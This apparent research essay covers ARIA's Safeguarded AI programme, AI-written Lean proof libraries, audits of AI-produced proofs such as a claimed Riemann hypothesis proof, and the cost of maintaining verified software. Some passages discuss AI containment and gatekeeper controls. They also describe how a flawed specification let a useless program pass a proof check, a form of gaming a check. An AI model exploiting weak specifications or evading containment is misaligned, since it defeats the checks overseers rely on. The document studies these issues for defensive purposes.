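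3. Another AI model searches for a proof that this network meets the specification in the world model. A proof checker, which is itself verified, checks the result.
4. The network gets control of the grid only if the check succeeds.

ARIA divided the programme into tooling, machine learning and applications. The tooling teams would create the language for writing world models, specifications and proofs. A machine-learning team would adapt the best AI models to use that language, and the applications teams would test the result in areas such as power grids, clinical trials and mobile networks.

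Dalrymple also hoped that a successful demonstration would change how AI developers and governments compete. In a simplified game-theoretic model, they could rationally agree to use very powerful AI only with guarantees if this approach made powerful AI safe to release within about 15 years and preserved more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. Dalrymple estimated that people in 2024 commonly expected it to take 30 years and preserve 3%, and hoped that the programme would shift those expectations to about 13 years and 6%. These figures are assumptions, but the goal of changing expectations explains why the programme needed an impressive demonstration as well as good tools.

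### £18 million for one non-profit

ARIA planned to give the whole machine-learning part, worth £18 million, to a single non-profit. In April 2025 it offered £1 million to up to five teams to prepare bids (ARIA, 2025). The main call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), followed in June and was open to other teams too. The winner would work in a secure environment, because ARIA thought the technology could do harm if it leaked or if its owners managed it badly.

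For the same reason, ARIA excluded for-profit companies and would not let a university host the work directly. An AI company could take part only by creating a British non-profit with its own board and legal structure. The board's only mission would be to ensure that decisions about developing and releasing the technology served humanity. Applicants had to explain how they would make the non-profit's key features hard to change and stop its inventions from passing to a spin-off or successor with other aims. They also needed conditional promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. A proposal could have up to 10 pages on the technical plan and up to 40 on the organization.

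The non-profit would also take over maintenance of the toolkit's code after the teams building it finished in August or September 2027. ARIA planned this handover before most of the code existed, but mentioned it only in a list of delivery dates. ARIA also asked applicants how they would pay for their work in the long term without its support.

### Why ARIA cancelled the award

Applications closed on 1 October 2025. In November, ARIA explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, that it had stopped the selection. Each of the last four or five leading AI models had been more capable than Dalrymple expected. Many of the skills the non-profit was supposed to develop now seemed likely to arrive "soon by default", and Dalrymple thought ARIA would probably end up choosing nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and the chief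 executive agreed.

Dalrymple was right about proof search. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, October 2026) reported that Anthropic and the verification company Theorem had used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A specialist team with £18 million would have struggled to keep up.

The argument is weaker for the rest of the technical work. The non-profit was also meant to train neural networks that are easy to verify against a model of a physical system. AI companies may not develop such networks by default, since few of their customers ask for a controller with a proven limit on the risk of a blackout. Writing good specifications also remains difficult, as the errors in CLEVER show.

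Dalrymple's argument also doesn't apply to the organizational half of the plan. Better AI models do not replace a board with a public mission or someone to maintain the toolkit. ARIA could have cancelled the research and still funded a much smaller non-profit to maintain the code. It is unclear whether ARIA considered this.

Dalrymple expected AI companies to use the toolkit for training because a proof checker's feedback is much harder to cheat than a set of tests. This is true as long as the specification is right. If the specification is flawed, a useless program can still pass the proof check, as the one that always returned an empty list did.

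In 2026 ARIA also cancelled the second phase of the applications work, which would have funded products for physical systems. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main web page, explains that ARIA had hoped to show a safer way to give people access to powerful AI than an open-ended chat service. This made most sense if the most dangerous models stayed under their developers' control, because attackers can avoid the gatekeeper if they can download a dangerous model. ARIA no longer believed that developers would keep that control.

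This second cancellation probably matters more for provable safety, because the applications teams were among the few people with funding to write world models. One of them, the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models of their work. ARIA let the first-phase projects run to their planned end and was considering extensions for a few, but it cancelled the larger round that would have turned such models into working products.

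### The 2026 thesis

By May 2026 Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, had replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple stayed on as a technical adviser. The programme's new thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now mainly pursues what Ammann calls societal resilience, which includes more secure software, hardware and infrastructure.

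This is a substantial retreat from the original aim. A gatekeeper would have limited what powerful AI systems could do, but secure software mostly protects people against attackers, whether human or AI. It can also help to contain an AI agent.

The table shows how the money was to be divided. The theory and platform figures come from two notices by Innovate UK Business Connect, a British innovation network, titled *Safeguarded AI* and *ARIA*. The figure for the first applications phase comes from ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page of late 2024.

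| Part of the programme | Announced funding | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theory | up to £3.5m for the first year | 22 projects, of which 15 were active in August 2026 |
| Platform and interfaces | £14.2m | completion originally due in August or September 2027 |
| Machine learning, preparation of bids | £1m | ARIA paid for up to five teams |
| Machine learning, main award | £18m | cancelled; ARIA moved the money to tooling |
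| Applications, first phase | £5.4m | second phase cancelled |
| Cybersecurity | £20m | eight projects by October 2026 |

These sums total £62.1 million, slightly more than the programme's budget, without counting the work on social questions. ARIA must have spent less than it announced on some parts or found extra money.

The theory teams are working on a common language for world models. A power grid, for example, involves continuously varying voltages, on/off switches, unpredictable weather and perhaps a neural network controller. Engineers describe each of these in a different mathematical language, and Ammann wants one framework that can combine them. A specification could then limit the probability of harm relative to the AI system doing nothing. Ammann compares the goal to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, which most business databases still use.

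The theory teams were originally due to deliver a full definition of the language in September 2026. ARIA's August list of *Safeguarded AI* theory projects still described a single "dissertation-length definition" as the intended output. Getting the teams on 22 projects, many in different branches of mathematics, to agree on one language was always going to be difficult. Mathlib's maintainers can settle such disagreements by refusing a change, but separate grant holders have no obvious equivalent.

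### A database that checks proofs

The toolkit's second part is a database for large numbers of AI agents that write models and proofs at the same time. It was still a set of design goals in May 2026, but an invented example shows how its main features are meant to work together.

Suppose a water tank overflows if the level rises above 100 cm. An open valve raises the level by at most 3 cm a minute. Once a minute, a controller checks the level and closes the valve if it is above 95 cm. If the water starts at or below 95 cm, it can never get higher than 95 + 3 = 98 cm, so the tank is safe. Two AI agents now try to change the design:

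1. The database stores the model, the controller and the safety theorem as linked objects instead of text files. It therefore knows that the theorem depends on the numbers 95 and 3.
2. The first agent works on its own copy, so it doesn't have to wait for the others. It raises the threshold to 96 cm to use more of the tank.
3. The agent can save this change as safe only if it supplies a proof. The checker confirms that 96 + 3 = 99, and rechecks only the theorems that depend on the threshold.
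4. A second agent learns that a new valve can raise the level by 5 cm a minute. It updates the model in its own copy and proves that 95 + 5 = 100, which is just safe.
5. The database tries to merge the two changes. The level could now reach 96 + 5 = 101 cm, so the database rejects the merge and reports that the no-overflow condition fails.
6. It keeps the failed attempt and the counterexample, which may save other agents from making the same mistake.

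A text-merging tool would accept both changes if they were on different lines. Mathlib's merge bot would catch the problem, but only after rebuilding part of the library, and it would report a broken proof somewhere in the code. That is good enough for a few dozen changes a day, but thousands of agents each trying many ideas an hour would need much faster answers.

For neural networks, the database would also store certificates, which are objects that are hard to find but easy to check. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, which gives each state of a system a number that falls as the system runs. This shows that the system settles down. An AI model can spend a long time searching for such a function, and a small checker can then confirm that it works.

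To avoid rechecking everything, the database has to rely on stored results from earlier checks, which adds risk to the trusted base. One of the Lean kernel's recent bugs arose from reusing stored results, and a checker that reuses far more of them, in parallel, will have more opportunities for similar mistakes. ARIA's cybersecurity teams may propose to verify proof checkers, which could help.

The database also can't show whether the real valve lets in more water than the model allows. Ammann expects people to spend most of their effort on assumptions like this one, and the third part of the toolkit is software to help them. It would point out hidden assumptions and unusual cases, and warn operators when measurements contradict the model. If a sensor showed the water rising by 6 cm in a minute, for example, the proof would no longer apply.

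The last part of the tooling work concerns social questions. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on this work lists six teams. Their subjects include AI systems that follow the law and ways to combine many people's views on acceptable risk. One team is studying how to prove that an AI system is safe without revealing private information about it. This could matter a lot because a regulator may need to rely on a proof about a model that its owner will not disclose.

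### Cybersecurity in eight-week sprints

After the cancellation, Dalrymple's first idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to run many of their connections over dedicated wires, but now often use the internet. A verified firewall could protect such a connection, probably without the operator having to replace the old equipment behind it. Dalrymple cited HACMS as a precedent, and Kathleen Fisher, who had led it, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

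In May 2026 ARIA broadened this idea into a £20 million call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026). It planned to fund three to six "blue teams", with £2.5–3.5 million each, to build and verify security software, and one "red team", with £2–3 million, to attack it. Work goes in cycles of eight weeks:

- For six weeks, each blue team builds a component and proves that it meets a stated specification. The red team can watch.
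- For one week, the red team tries to break every component and records what it did.
- For the last week, the blue teams study the reports and agree on their next target with ARIA.

One of ARIA's example targets is the part of a private network that decides which devices may connect to each other. The specification would require that a device can find and reach only what the access policy permits, even after someone changes a key or withdraws access. For example, a thief could not use a stolen laptop's old settings to get in after its access was withdrawn. The proof would assume that the encryption works and that whoever issues the devices' identities is trustworthy.

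ARIA argues that defenders should eventually win this kind of contest, because attackers need software to do something its designers did not intend, and a complete proof rules that out. This holds only within the trusted base, and seL4's cache bug is an example of what can lie outside it. The argument also does not cover phishing, faulty configuration or supply chain attacks. ARIA estimates that the attacks it does cover account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cybercrime.

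This work is almost certainly urgent. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two OpenAI models beat the hardest simulated network that Britain's AI Security Institute had built.

AI may be shifting the cost of verification from people's time to computing. The cost of seL4's first proof was almost entirely people's time. ARIA expects a blue team to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. A team that starts in September 2026 has time for about seven cycles, so computing could cost £1.4 million, around half of its grant.

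By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, with targets ranging from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Even if one of the eight is the red team, this is more than ARIA had planned. Seven blue teams and a red team would cost at least £19.5 million at the advertised rates, so either the grants are at the low end or ARIA has raised the budget. The larger number of projects also means more work for the red team, which expected to deal with three to five systems at a time. A component that withstands one week of attack has passed a weaker test than in HACMS, where the attackers had six weeks, although AI tools will make up for some of the difference.

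The first cycle was due to end in late October, and no red-team results seem to be public yet. During it, Anthropic and Theorem announced their proofs about 123 libraries. Dalrymple's reason for cancelling the non-profit also applies here. If AI companies can produce such proofs on their own, ARIA's teams have to contribute something else. They probably can, because ARIA judges them on their choice of target, the realism of their specification and whether anybody adopts the result. ARIA also requires them to publish all specifications and proofs, though they may keep ownership of the software. Outsiders could therefore reuse the specifications and check what a team has proved, as Symbolic Software did with libcrux.

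Applications for further blue teams remain open. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice listed 31 October 2026 as the latest cut-off. In early December, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page listed no date for the next cut-off and stated that ARIA might make no awards in a given round. All projects must finish by the end of November 2027, so a team starting in February would have time for about five cycles.

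### Who will maintain the toolkit

ARIA's tooling teams must normally publish their work as open source. That will let others use and repair the toolkit but, as with HACMS's tools, an open licence provides no funding for repairs. With the non-profit gone, nobody has the job of taking over the code either. Ammann lists "how to steward an open-source commons" among the programme's unanswered questions, and mentions maintenance, documentation, standards and governance.

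Five maintainers would cost $1 million a year at the earlier guess of $200,000 per person-year, a small fraction of the cancelled award. But Ammann wrote in May 2026 that the tooling part was fully funded, so ARIA had apparently committed all of that money. Upkeep after 2027 would need a new source of funding.

A shortage of users may be a bigger problem. ARIA's toolkit has a new language and will start without an established community like Lean's or a library like Mathlib. Even ARIA's own cybersecurity teams do not have to use it. ARIA's essay *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* tells them to "take whatever AI and tooling you can get your hands on". If the toolkit is finished in September 2027, as originally planned, the teams could use the complete version for only one full cycle. The extra £18 million may speed up the work, and ARIA has said it will look for ways to extend the programme's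 scope, but few people outside the programme are likely to rely on the toolkit by the time its funding ends.

ARIA therefore has to find a steward before it can show much demand. It allowed about nine months between the first call for the cancelled non-profit, in April 2025, and the planned start of work. On the same schedule, ARIA would need to issue a call for proposals by about the end of 2026 for an organization to take over the code in September 2027.

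## Libraries written by AI agents under human direction

ARIA dropped its £18 million non-profit largely because AI models were learning to write proofs without its help. In several projects around Lean, people now decide what to prove, AI agents write the proofs, and Lean's kernel checks them. The projects differ mainly in who makes sure that the definitions and statements are right, which the kernel cannot do.

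### Tau Ceti

The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative are incubating Tau Ceti as a single coherent library like Mathlib, except that AI agents write all the code. People write "roadmaps", which describe an area of mathematics and a plan for formalizing it. Current subjects include partial differential equations and reductive algebraic groups. A contribution goes through these steps:

1. A mathematician proposes a roadmap, and other people review it. Both may use AI to help.
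2. A contributor starts an AI agent and pays for its computing. The agent gives priority to repairs and reviews. Otherwise it picks a roadmap item that nobody has claimed.
3. The agent writes definitions and proofs and opens a pull request, with at most 3,000 added lines.
4. Servers check that the code compiles, passes Mathlib's linters and adds no axioms. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so an agent that could add axioms could "prove" anything.
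5. AI reviewers judge the pull request against public rubrics that people wrote. Each verdict is "approval", "changes requested" or "block".
6. The agent revises the code if necessary, and a bot merges it once it passes.

The rubrics cover correctness as well as matters such as generality and naming. Reviewers also look for vacuous statements, such as any claim about even primes greater than 2, which is true because there are none.

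The roadmaps are mostly ordinary text with a little Lean, so agents write most of the formal definitions as well as the proofs. Possibly nobody reads these definitions and proofs. Tau Ceti's developers concede that the definitions can't be trusted at first. They expect trust to grow as agents prove more theorems about the definitions, because a wrong definition will often make a well-known theorem impossible to prove.

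The AI company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement of the theorem is in Tau Ceti. According to the Xena Project, the file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs the project, had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is good evidence for a theorem that mathematicians already believed. It would be much weaker for a new world model of a power grid, because there is no famous theorem to test the model against.

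Tau Ceti's developers admit they have almost no budget for reviews. They have built a system to review every pull request automatically, but it is switched off for now. Contributors can run reviews on their own AI subscriptions. Eventually the developers want the largest contributors to provide the money or computing for everyone's reviews. They do not seem to have published the library's total cost.

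They are also comparing AI reviewers, using people and other AI models as judges. This is worth doing because the AI reviewer that Xie and colleagues tested on Mathlib approved nearly everything.

Tau Ceti follows Mathlib's design decisions but does not submit its code to Mathlib, so it does not lengthen Mathlib's review queue. Mathlib's contributors may adapt any of its code. Tau Ceti's developers also promise to delete material that interferes with a student's project, because a student may need to be the first to formalize something that an agent could formalize overnight.

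### Hex

Hex is a family of programs for computational algebra. People write the specifications, and agents write both the programs and the proofs.

The specification for a program that factors polynomials might require that the factors multiply to give the original polynomial. A program that returned x² − 1 unchanged would satisfy this, so the specification also needs a clause that no factor can be split further. The program then has to return x − 1 and x + 1, up to constant multiples. An agent can use any algorithm that meets both clauses and later replace it with a faster one without anyone having to review the specification again.

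The Lean FRO describes Hex as already competitive with the best unverified software, but its roadmap gives no speed measurements, size or cost. Hex's division of labour is closer to what provable safety needs than Tau Ceti's is, because people write Hex's formal statements. But algebra is an easy place to start, because its specifications are often short and experts agree on them.

### Palomar

Palomar is a registry of results that people or AI systems have proved in Lean elsewhere. Kim Morrison launched it in August 2026, and it is another project that the Lean FRO is incubating, together with ICARM, a US institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao, who sits on its advisory board, compares it to a preprint server for Lean proofs. As Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, explains, a submission has three main parts:

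- a "challenge file", which states the results briefly in readable Lean;
- a "solution module", which proves them and can be any length;
- a description in ordinary language, with disclosures about the project.

Lean's Comparator tool confirms that the solution proves exactly what the challenge file states. A language model then judges whether the plain-language description matches that statement. Tao stresses that this falls well short of peer review.

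An earlier project planned a stricter second check. *VibeRegistry / slopnet* (GasStationManager, 2026) announced a registry in which human experts could sign off on each statement. The registry had two entries at the time and would probably have struggled to find enough experts for many more.

Palomar's *Registry of Lean-verified mathematics* publishes each result's exact statement, the libraries it uses and the review comments. Users of libcrux had no comparable record of which proofs somebody had checked. Tao registered the first result, a proof of Sendov's conjecture, on 13 August. An entry from 4 December is numbered 89, so the registry is still small if the numbers run in sequence. It records a snapshot of each project and leaves repairs to the authors.

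### The "merely true" proposal

Morrison and Johan Commelin's "merely true" library would have far looser rules than Tau Ceti. In the proposal, which thequantummilkman quotes in full, anyone with an identifiable account could contribute. Nobody would review pull requests, which would merge automatically if they compiled without `sorry` or added axioms. The library could contain duplicate definitions and clumsy proofs, and contributors could rewrite or delete each other's work.

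Whenever Mathlib moved to a new version of Lean, the maintainers would save a copy of the old library, upgrade, and delete every file that no longer compiled. Agents could then repair the deleted files and restore them.

The main argument for a shared library of AI-written proofs is that it would take almost none of the human reviewers' time. It would also collect the proofs in one open place, where other AI developers could use them as training data. But thequantummilkman doubts that AI start-ups would contribute to a shared library when they could keep control of their work and take full credit for it elsewhere. He or she also expects that people would have to settle disputes over deletions.

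The deletions could be very large. Ilin reports that 97 of the 191 projects in Lean Pool, the AI-maintained archive, failed to compile when the archive moved to the stable version of Lean 4.34. Under the "merely true" rules, each of the 97 would have lost at least one file, along with any files that depended on it. thequantummilkman would rather keep the statements, replace broken proofs with `sorry` and let AI fill the gaps. This seems better, because the statements are harder to replace than the proofs.

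A broader objection is that proofs nobody can build on may do harm. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues argue in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that a poor formalization of a known result is worse than none. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to complete a volunteer project on sphere packing, but the volunteers could hardly use the resulting proof. They tried to clean up the code for the eight-dimensional case, found this more trouble than it was worth, and started again with AI help.

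Morrison and Commelin helped write that article. This doesn't have to be a contradiction, because "merely true" would keep rough proofs separate from Mathlib, with little guarantee of their quality. It would be harmful if funders or AI companies treated a subject as finished once it had a rough proof.

Rough proofs are more valuable when people doubt the result. OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, was mostly incomprehensible, but Avigad and colleagues say the accompanying Lean code removed most doubts about whether it was correct. A rough proof that a controller stays within safe limits would be similarly valuable, because its users would need it to be right but would rarely want to build on it.

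Lean Pool falls between "merely true" and Mathlib. It requires linters and an AI review but keeps projects separate. According to Ilin, it grew from 211 projects and 3.2 million lines in September 2026 to 406 projects and 14.9 million lines by late November. Its early AI reviews had a median cost of 20 cents. A later version used much more computing, worth a median of $89 over six reviews, before a redesign and a pause. At $200,000 per person-year, $89 would pay for a little under an hour of an expert's time. Nobody independently checked the reviews' accuracy, and AI wrote nearly all of the paper that reports these figures.

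### What OpenAI's Lean code did not settle

About 45% of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October came with Lean code, but that code does not always cover the paper's main result. Among 290 theorems with code, Xena found about 38 whose code does not state the main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that Lean had confirmed every main result, and Buzzard suspects that it released the papers before some formalizations were complete.

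*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14 others. The withdrawn papers had no Lean code and contained a sign error, a kind of mistake Lean is very good at catching.

GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains how much of OpenAI's December disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was checked in Lean. The Lean proof covers one exotic sphere, a space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. One is enough to disprove the conjecture. OpenAI's six papers also state that infinitely many exist, which the Lean proof does not cover.

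### Four tests for AI-written proofs

The Xena Project sets four tests for a Lean project, especially one that AI wrote:

1. **Does the Lean statement match the informal one?** A person who knows both Lean and the subject has to read it, along with any definitions that Mathlib does not already contain. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, tell mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements for this reason, even if AI writes all their code.
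2. **Does the code compile?** Somebody other than the author should try it, in an isolated environment in case the code does damage. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.
3. **Does the code prove that statement?** A large project can redefine a familiar name or symbol, so a theorem may look right and mean something else. The remedy is to write the statement in a separate file that imports only trusted libraries and let a tool compare it with what the project proves.
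4. **Is the proof valid?** One exports the proof as plain data and runs several independent kernels on it. Because the kernels only read this data, malicious code in the project cannot interfere with them.

Only the first test needs an expert in the subject. The others need computers and people who know Lean's tools.

### The audit of the Riemann hypothesis proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that there was no paper, only a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code. One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed this joint statement, which goes through Xena's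 tests in order.

The first test took little work because Mathlib already contained the Riemann hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. Mathlib's version says that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must return a value for every input, so Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis excludes that point.

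For the second test, dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. For the third, the community put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two tools, Comparator and a mode of con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's code proves that statement.

For the fourth, volunteers ran several kernels. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded these results on the first evening, using Claude to run the checks:

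| Checker | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Lean's official kernel, on the compiled files | accepted all 175,187 |
| nanoda | accepted the exported proof in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, latest version | accepted the exported proof in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | accepted all compiled files, five of them only with a higher step limit |
| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean 4.36 | declined, because they did not support one type in the proof |
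| lean4lean, as shipped with Lean 4.36 | could not read files from the older version of Lean that the proof used |

Con-ron was among the checkers that had accepted the proof by the time of the joint statement. Sutherland also confirmed that the project's Mathlib files were identical to the official ones. A modified file could have changed the definition of the zeta function while leaving the theorem's statement looking the same.

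Without a journal or a contract, volunteers checked a proof that nobody could have read in a day. They could do this because Mathlib's reviewers had already examined the definitions. They could have run the last three tests just as quickly on Axiom's classification of finite simple groups, but somebody would still have had to read its 5,600 lines of definitions.

Most people will have to take the result on trust. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Similarly, a regulator who accepts a safety proof could rerun the kernels but would probably have to trust somebody else's judgement of the specification.

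### Who repairs code that no person wrote

Tau Ceti has an open-source licence, so anyone may copy and change it. The AI agents can't be held accountable for the code, although Tau Ceti's developers describe them as owning it. People control the roadmaps, the review rubrics and the servers, and contributors pay for the agents that do the repairs, so the repairs would stop if the contributors stopped paying. Mathlib has a similar weakness, but its maintainers can usually explain why a definition looks the way it does, whereas perhaps nobody can do so for Tau Ceti.

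As long as funding lasts, agents seem able to keep Tau Ceti up to date with Mathlib. Every hour, a program checks for a newer working version of Mathlib. It opens one pull request for the update and keeps the target version fixed while agents repair whatever broke. The update merges only after a full build and review. Users should still rely only on tagged versions of Tau Ceti, because the developers don't audit the security of the versions in between.

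Lean Pool reports that agents repaired 97 projects broken by the upgrade to Lean 4.34. The whole archive compiled again after some further work to make the repairs compatible with each other. Agents have also shortened many of its proofs. One round of changes removed about 55,000 lines and cut the build time by 6%, but another removed 12,500 lines and made the build 5% slower. People still oversee what gets merged.

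If agents can write proofs this easily, replacing a broken proof may be simpler than repairing it. Suppose an update breaks the proof that insertion sort works. An agent can write another, and nobody has to read it because the kernel will check it against the same two clauses. But if the update changes the definition of "permutation", the specification may now mean something different. The kernel would accept a proof of the new meaning without warning, so a person has to check the definition. Regenerating proofs can therefore replace much of the work of maintaining them, but not the work of maintaining definitions and specifications.

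Rewriting from scratch works best for a finished result with a short statement, such as one in Palomar. In a shared library, other people's proofs depend on the names and exact forms of hundreds of thousands of theorems, so an agent that rewrote the library from scratch would have to preserve all of these to avoid breaking those proofs.

A user could also leave a proof alone and keep using the old version of Lean. The proof would remain valid but become harder to combine with newer work. It can also become harder to recheck, as happened when the newer lean4lean failed on Alpöge's files after only three versions.

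The resources needed to regenerate a large proof are still unclear. Anthropic's system took 11 days to write its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and new versions of Lean have recently come out about once a month. At that speed, regenerating the proof for every version would keep agents working more than a third of the time.

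## Cost, upkeep, incentives and handover compared

Most of these projects never published what they cost, and several still have their first funder.

| Project | Who paid first | Effort or money | Size | Who maintains it | What contributors gain | After the first funder left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathlib | nobody; volunteers wrote it | unknown; $5m gift in 2025 | 2.4m lines | 28 maintainers, with some paid help | enjoyment, standing, free upkeep of their results | had no first funder |
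| Archive of Formal Proofs | universities, mainly in Munich | unknown | 5.3m lines | editors and Isabelle's developers | citable publication, free upkeep | Munich group closing, no agreed host |
| Mizar's library | unknown | unknown | 3.2–3.7m lines | library committee | journal article | unknown; growth has slowed |
| seL4 | Australian government | 22 person-years up to the first proof | 10,000 lines of C, over 1m of proof | Proofcraft, UNSW and other committers | salaries, papers, a secure base for products | UNSW supported the team; its leaders founded Proofcraft |
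| CompCert | French public research | about 6 person-years by 2018 | about 100,000 lines | INRIA and AbsInt | papers, licence income | INRIA has stayed |
| HACL* | INRIA, Microsoft Research, Carnegie Mellon | unknown | 245,000 lines of F* | Cryspen, among others | papers, contracts | still in use; new algorithms went into libcrux |
| HACMS | DARPA | about $106m | unknown | seL4's team for seL4; nobody named for Ivory and Tower | salaries | seL4 continued; other tools uncertain |
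| DeepSpec | US National Science Foundation | $10m | unknown | a separate team for each part | papers, doctorates | parts continued separately |
| Lean | Microsoft | unknown; perhaps $14–23m for the FRO's staff | unknown | Lean FRO | salaries | donors paid for a non-profit |
| Safeguarded AI's toolkit | ARIA | £14.2m, plus money from a cancelled £18m award | unfinished | grant holders until 2027 | grants | no successor named |
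| Tau Ceti | Lean FRO, Mathlib Initiative, contributors | unknown | unknown | AI agents that contributors pay for | an open library that follows their roadmaps | still has its first funders |

### Why lines of proof do not compare

Size is known for more of these projects than cost, but it is a poor guide to cost. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on Gernot Heiser's blog, uses sorting to explain why. A proof that a program's output is in ascending order is shorter than a proof that the output also contains the right numbers. Because the program is the same, the longer proof makes the verification look less efficient even though it establishes more.

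The size of the specification matters more. Heiser cites a 2015 finding by Matichuk and colleagues that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. seL4 has 19 lines of handwritten proof per line of code, and SeKVM, another verified system, has about 6. But seL4's specification is 2.9 times as long (4,900 lines against 1,700). By the square rule, its proof should be about 8 times as long, and it is only 7 times as long. The argument about specifications is sound, although Heiser helped create seL4 and has a stake in this comparison, and his post covers only six systems.

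If the square law holds, splitting a specification into ten independent parts would cut total proof effort to about a tenth, because each part would need a hundredth of the original effort. Real parts are never fully independent, and Heiser doubts that anyone could split seL4 this way, because almost everything in it depends on everything else.

Even published effort figures can be wrong. In 2009, the seL4 team quoted an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line for EAL6 certification. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) corrects this to $1,000 and calls the earlier figure "an embarrassing typo". Conventional certification of seL4 would therefore have cost about $8.7 million rather than $87 million, and Trustworthy Systems also calculates the lower figure. The team puts its own cost at $362 per line, against an earlier estimate of $500, so seL4 cost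 between a third and a half of the conventional price. This is still a good result, but the saving is much smaller than the 2009 figure implied.

### A model of twenty years' cost

A simple model helps to show where the money goes:

*total cost = building + the sum over all years of (broken proofs × cost of one repair + review)*

For a component like seL4, nobody has counted the broken proofs, but Klein and colleagues recorded what it cost to re-prove the system after different kinds of change. The model uses those costs. How often each change happens and how long review takes are guesses:

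- Building takes 13 person-years, 2 for the code and 11 for the proof. General tools and libraries already exist.
- Each year brings ten small optimisations, at 2.5 days of proof work each, and four independent features, at a week each.
- Every five years brings one large feature (1.75 person-years of proof work) and one fundamental change (1 person-year).
- Reviewing changes and running the proof servers takes a quarter of a person-year annually.

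For a library like Mathlib, even the building cost is a guess:

- People write 2.4 million lines at 20,000 lines per person-year. The rate was about 15,000 for seL4 and 25,000 for Hales's Kepler proof. This uses line counts across systems, for lack of anything better.
- The library then stays the same size. Each upgrade breaks one proof per 1,500 lines, roughly the rate Luan and colleagues found in the AFP, and each year brings the equivalent of four such upgrades.
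- A repair takes 20 minutes.
- Contributors open 5,000 pull requests a year, fewer than Mathlib now gets, and each takes an hour of expert time over all rounds of review.

With 220 working days or 1,800 hours in a year, the results in person-years are:

| Cost over twenty years | Component like seL4 | Library like Mathlib |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building | 13 | 120 |
| Repairs | 15 | 24 |
| Review | 5 | 56 |
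| Total | 33 | 200 |

Upkeep makes up 60% of the work on the component, and most of it comes from just eight big changes. If those came every two years instead of every five, the total would rise to about 50 person-years. A developer on the seL4 mailing list calls predicting the effort of re-proof "a bit of a black art", so a funder should expect surprises. By contrast, the library's repairs are small and numerous, and review takes more than twice as much work as all of them together.

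At $200,000 per person-year, upkeep costs $200,000 a year for the component and $800,000 for the library. The seL4 Foundation expected about $250,000 in membership fees in 2025, so fees on that scale could roughly pay for the component's routine upkeep if nothing else needed the money. Gerko's $5 million for Mathlib would cover the library's upkeep for about six years.

Real projects cost more than this because people keep extending them. Klein and colleagues list another 8.5 person-years for a faster message path, security proofs, binary verification and work on system set-up, nearly all of it after the first proof in 2009. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, reports that the proofs had grown to well over a million lines by March 2026. Andronick (2019), in *A Million Lines of Proof About a Moving Target*, points out that seL4 has many separate proofs for different properties, processors and features,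 and developers have to update them all as the code changes. The model also leaves out computing costs and any move to a new proof assistant, such as Mathlib's move to Lean 4.

### How much AI saves on proofs

In July 2026 the programmer Adam Langley wrote a decompressor in Lean for Zstandard, a widely used compression format, partly to find out how much of the proving AI could do. His post *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes the results. The proofs cover only the function that builds one of the decompressor's decoding tables.

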